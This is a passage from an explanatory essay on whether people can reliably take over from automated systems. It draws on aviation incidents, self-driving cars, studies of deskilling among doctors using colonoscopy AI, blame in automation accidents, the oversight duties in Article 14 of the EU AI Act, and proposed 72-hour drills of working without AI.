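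Finally, the colleague she wakes may feel ready before he is, as people with sleep inertia often do. Suppose he says after 30 minutes that he is fit to work, but he really needs 45. With a mean of 40 minutes, his chance of success if he waits until 45 is 0.26 instead of 0.38, and she would have done better to improvise. If he starts at 30 minutes anyway, with half his normal chance of success, it is 0.19. Starting groggy at 30 minutes is better than waiting until 45 only if the mean is below about 22 minutes. She could ask him to explain the fault back to her and say what he intends to do first, rather than ask how he feels. This takes a minute and gives her something to check against the gauge.

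## Whether people should be the fallback at all

The geologist on the Mars ship had to choose between making the repair herself and leaving it to a sleeping colleague because the ship's designers made people the fallback for the cooling system. They could have built a ship that stays cool by itself until somebody is ready, or had the crew run the cooling by hand often enough to stay good at it. People who build, operate and regulate automatic controllers disagree about which of these to rely on.

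### A ready person, a safe machine or shared control

Pilots' unions oppose leaving one pilot alone in the cruise because they want a trained person ready at all times. US aviation law also relies on a person being in charge. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites a federal rule, unchanged for decades, that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation.

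The case for a human fallback rests on the premise that a trained person on the spot can handle what the designers missed. Wilmore did this when he held Starliner steady near the space station. But the Air France co-pilots were trained, awake and at the controls, and they stalled an aircraft that could still fly. The captain of Qantas 72 was ready, but his stick had no effect for two seconds. Several captains in the A320 experiment believed they had briefly fallen asleep while flying alone. Keeping someone in place therefore doesn't guarantee that they are ready. NATS's figures for on-site specialists suggest that it can also cost far more than calling them sooner.

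Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, aimed to build a car that could manage without a driver. According to Elish, it switched to this goal after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which a car drives itself except in the most unexpected or difficult situations. On this view, a controller should reach a safe state without human help.

That works only if a safe state exists and the controller can detect when to enter it. A car in a slow traffic jam can usually stop, but an airliner cannot. In the San Francisco blackout, stopping was fairly safe for each car's passengers, but the stopped cars together delayed an ambulance. Limiting flights kept aircraft safe when NATS's computer stopped, but it severely disrupted airlines and passengers. Waymo's cars have also driven into flooded streets, evidently because they failed to detect that they should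 stop. Waymo still relies on remote helpers, so people remain part of its fallback even without a driver in the car.

Bainbridge wanted operators to control the process by hand for part of every shift, so that they stay in practice. This assumes that ordinary work prepares people for rare emergencies. The Starliner crew, who had flown the ship by hand on launch day, support that assumption. But all three Air France pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, and none applied it in the emergency. People who supervise AI agents take part in the work all day by approving actions, yet they stop looking closely at what they approve. Practice probably helps only if it uses the skills that an emergency will require.

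A designer can combine these approaches. For example, a car can brake by itself and then leave the driver to find a way round the obstacle. The disagreement matters most where the machine can't hold a safe state for long enough, because someone must then choose between paying for people who are always ready to take over and doing without the machine.

### Whether doctors lose skill by using AI

Evidence on the loss of skill now comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Because staff can switch it off, researchers can count how many growths doctors find without it.

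Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it.

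The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

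The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have changed the mix of patients and left the doctors more hurried. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

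The examinations done with AI give a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these patients, down from the 28.4 per cent the same doctors had found without AI a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, this device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the earlier rate to about 34 per cent. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if those centres had simply had an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

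*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

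| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed about as well after the AI was taken away as before they had it. The experienced ones showed no significant change in any phase. The trial had so few doctors that it could have missed a real loss, and the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish fall. These doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

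The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. That would help a clinic that stops using AI, but it would help less in a takeover, because the operator was relying on the controller minutes earlier, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

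A third study, *Long-term Impact*, is more reassuring. It followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their work without AI. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed this result but noted that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

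If the Polish result is right, it casts doubt on Bainbridge's remedy of a short spell of manual control in each shift. The doctors did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI in the later period, far more practice than that, and their detection rate still fell. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to support become less motivated and focused when it is missing. More practice might not fix this. A clinic could instead tell each doctor their detection rate on the days without AI.

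### Who takes the blame

Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

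One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. The president's commission described problems throughout the organisation but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident, and newspapers put human error in their headlines.

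In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off whenever that software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators described the software failures two months later.

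Elish thinks certification makes such blame more likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a takeover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under that standard. The UN's ten-second rule for cars could have the same effect.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. Her argument is therefore about a risk of blame, which seems greatest when an accident gets immediate publicity and a person was visibly at the controls.

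The usual reply is that someone must be accountable, and a machine cannot be. Elish accepts that this makes it reasonable to hold people responsible. A captain with final authority can also act without waiting for permission, which is valuable in an emergency, and a driver who could never be at fault might pay less attention. But designers, managers and regulators can be held accountable too, so the need for accountability does not explain why it should fall on whoever was at the controls.

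A request to take over seems fair if most trained people in the same condition, with the same warning and displays, would succeed. Manufacturers and regulators can test this in a simulator. If eight in ten rested drivers avoid a certain collision, investigators can reasonably ask the other two what they were doing, but if eight in ten fail, the designer should explain why the car relied on them. The test must use people in the states the system allows, such as just woken or watching a film, because alert volunteers would succeed more often than the system's actual users.

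By this test, the Air France co-pilots deserve only part of the blame they received. Earlier crews also seem to have left out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so that omission was normal and mainly a problem for Airbus, the airlines and the regulators. But the earlier crews didn't climb steeply into a stall, so the co-pilots deserve some blame for doing that.

A controller may still be right to ask for help when the person will probably fail. If a car is about to hit something and its controller has no options left, alerting the driver does no harm and might work. But the manufacturer should not treat the alert as transferring responsibility to the driver.

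### Telling or waking people who cannot help

There are good reasons to tell people they are in danger even when they can do nothing about the fault. They may be able to protect themselves, as passengers on Qantas 72 could by fastening their seat belts. They may also know more than others assume. Williams could not repair Starliner's thrusters from the space station, but she listened to the meetings about her return and saw a weakness in the ground test. And if nothing can be done, people may want to send a message, pray or make peace with someone, and keeping the danger from them takes that choice away.

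Telling someone who is awake usually does little harm, but waking someone can be dangerous. On the Mars ship, warming could harm the sleeper, and if oxygen was limited, everyone the geologist woke would use it up faster, reducing everyone's chance of survival. Most alarms may also be false. Someone who wakes to learn that she has 20 minutes left and can do nothing may suffer for no benefit, though some people would still want to know.

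The crew could settle much of this before departure, as patients do when they leave instructions about their treatment. Each person could say whether they want to be woken if they are in danger but can't help. The geologist should follow these wishes when waking someone affects only that person, but not when it would use up oxygen the others need. The crew should agree on that exception in advance too. If she is unsure whether a sleeper could help, she should lean towards waking them, since she may be wrong to think that nobody can help.

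An on-call engineer has agreed to be woken for work and can usually sleep later. A resting pilot has agreed too, but needs the sleep to land safely, so a colleague who wakes him for a minor problem takes away rest that the passengers depend on. The passengers have no say in the pilot's agreement or the colleague's decision to wake him. They can reasonably expect the airline to have rules on when to wake a pilot, so that the choice does not depend on how reluctant one pilot is to disturb another.

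### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
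- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that use the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

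None of this applies yet. The duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and critical infrastructure, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the deadline for high-risk AI in products covered by the Act's Annex I moved back 12 months, to August 2028. Cars and aircraft mostly have their own safety rules, so Article 14 would not directly govern many of the takeovers described so far.

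Even once Article 14 applies, it will give people the power to stop a system without ensuring that they can do its work. Stopping may be enough for software that ranks job applicants, because the applications can wait, but it is not enough for a system that decides which hospital patients need attention first, because patients keep arriving. NATS's computer stopped by itself, so a stop button would not have helped. The difficulty was handling flight plans without the computer. An organisation could meet every requirement in the list above with staff who understand the system well, notice its mistakes and press the button promptly, but have never done the job without the system.

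### Running for 72 hours without AI

One proposal from discussions of AI safety is to test whether people can serve as the fallback by requiring an institution to work for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed limits on errors. A chemical plant, for example, would decide in advance which events require staff to switch the AI off and which operator may do so without asking. It would then measure how long the staff take to bring the process under stable manual control, how many errors they make, and how many of them have taken part in a drill. When the AI is switched back on, it would at first only advise while people continue to run the plant.

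No institution appears to have published the results of a full 72-hour drill in 2025 or 2026. Some security teams hold tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an AI failure. These can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the system off, but they can't test whether an operator can keep a distillation column stable by hand. The last phase of the Norwegian trial, which finished in June 2025, is probably closer to a real test. Doctors worked without AI for months while researchers counted what the doctors found. But the doctors knew in advance that the AI would be removed, and nothing else had gone wrong.

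The NATS failure shows why the length of a drill matters. A one-hour exercise would have revealed the bottlenecks in entering flight plans by hand, but not what happens once the stored flight data runs out. A three-day drill would also include several shift changes, so the institution could not rely on one employee who remembers the old method. But the choice of 72 hours is arbitrary, and a better length would be the time the institution expects to need to repair or replace the AI, plus some margin.

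The institution also has to decide how much service counts as working, because a drill can only show how much it would keep. NATS staff working by hand could enter less than a tenth of the flight plans that the computer handles when traffic is busy. They could perhaps have continued at that rate for 72 hours, and every aircraft would have been safe, but most flights would not have left the ground.

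Live drills can also do harm. If the AI caused the difference between the Polish examinations with and without it, switching it off would leave adenomas undetected in about three more patients per hundred. A hospital could instead test its doctors on recorded colonoscopies, which would put no patient at risk. A chemical plant could start on a simulator, then switch off the AI for one unit on a quiet day with the automatic shutdown system still armed. Staff who fail the simulator exercise should get more practice before the live one.
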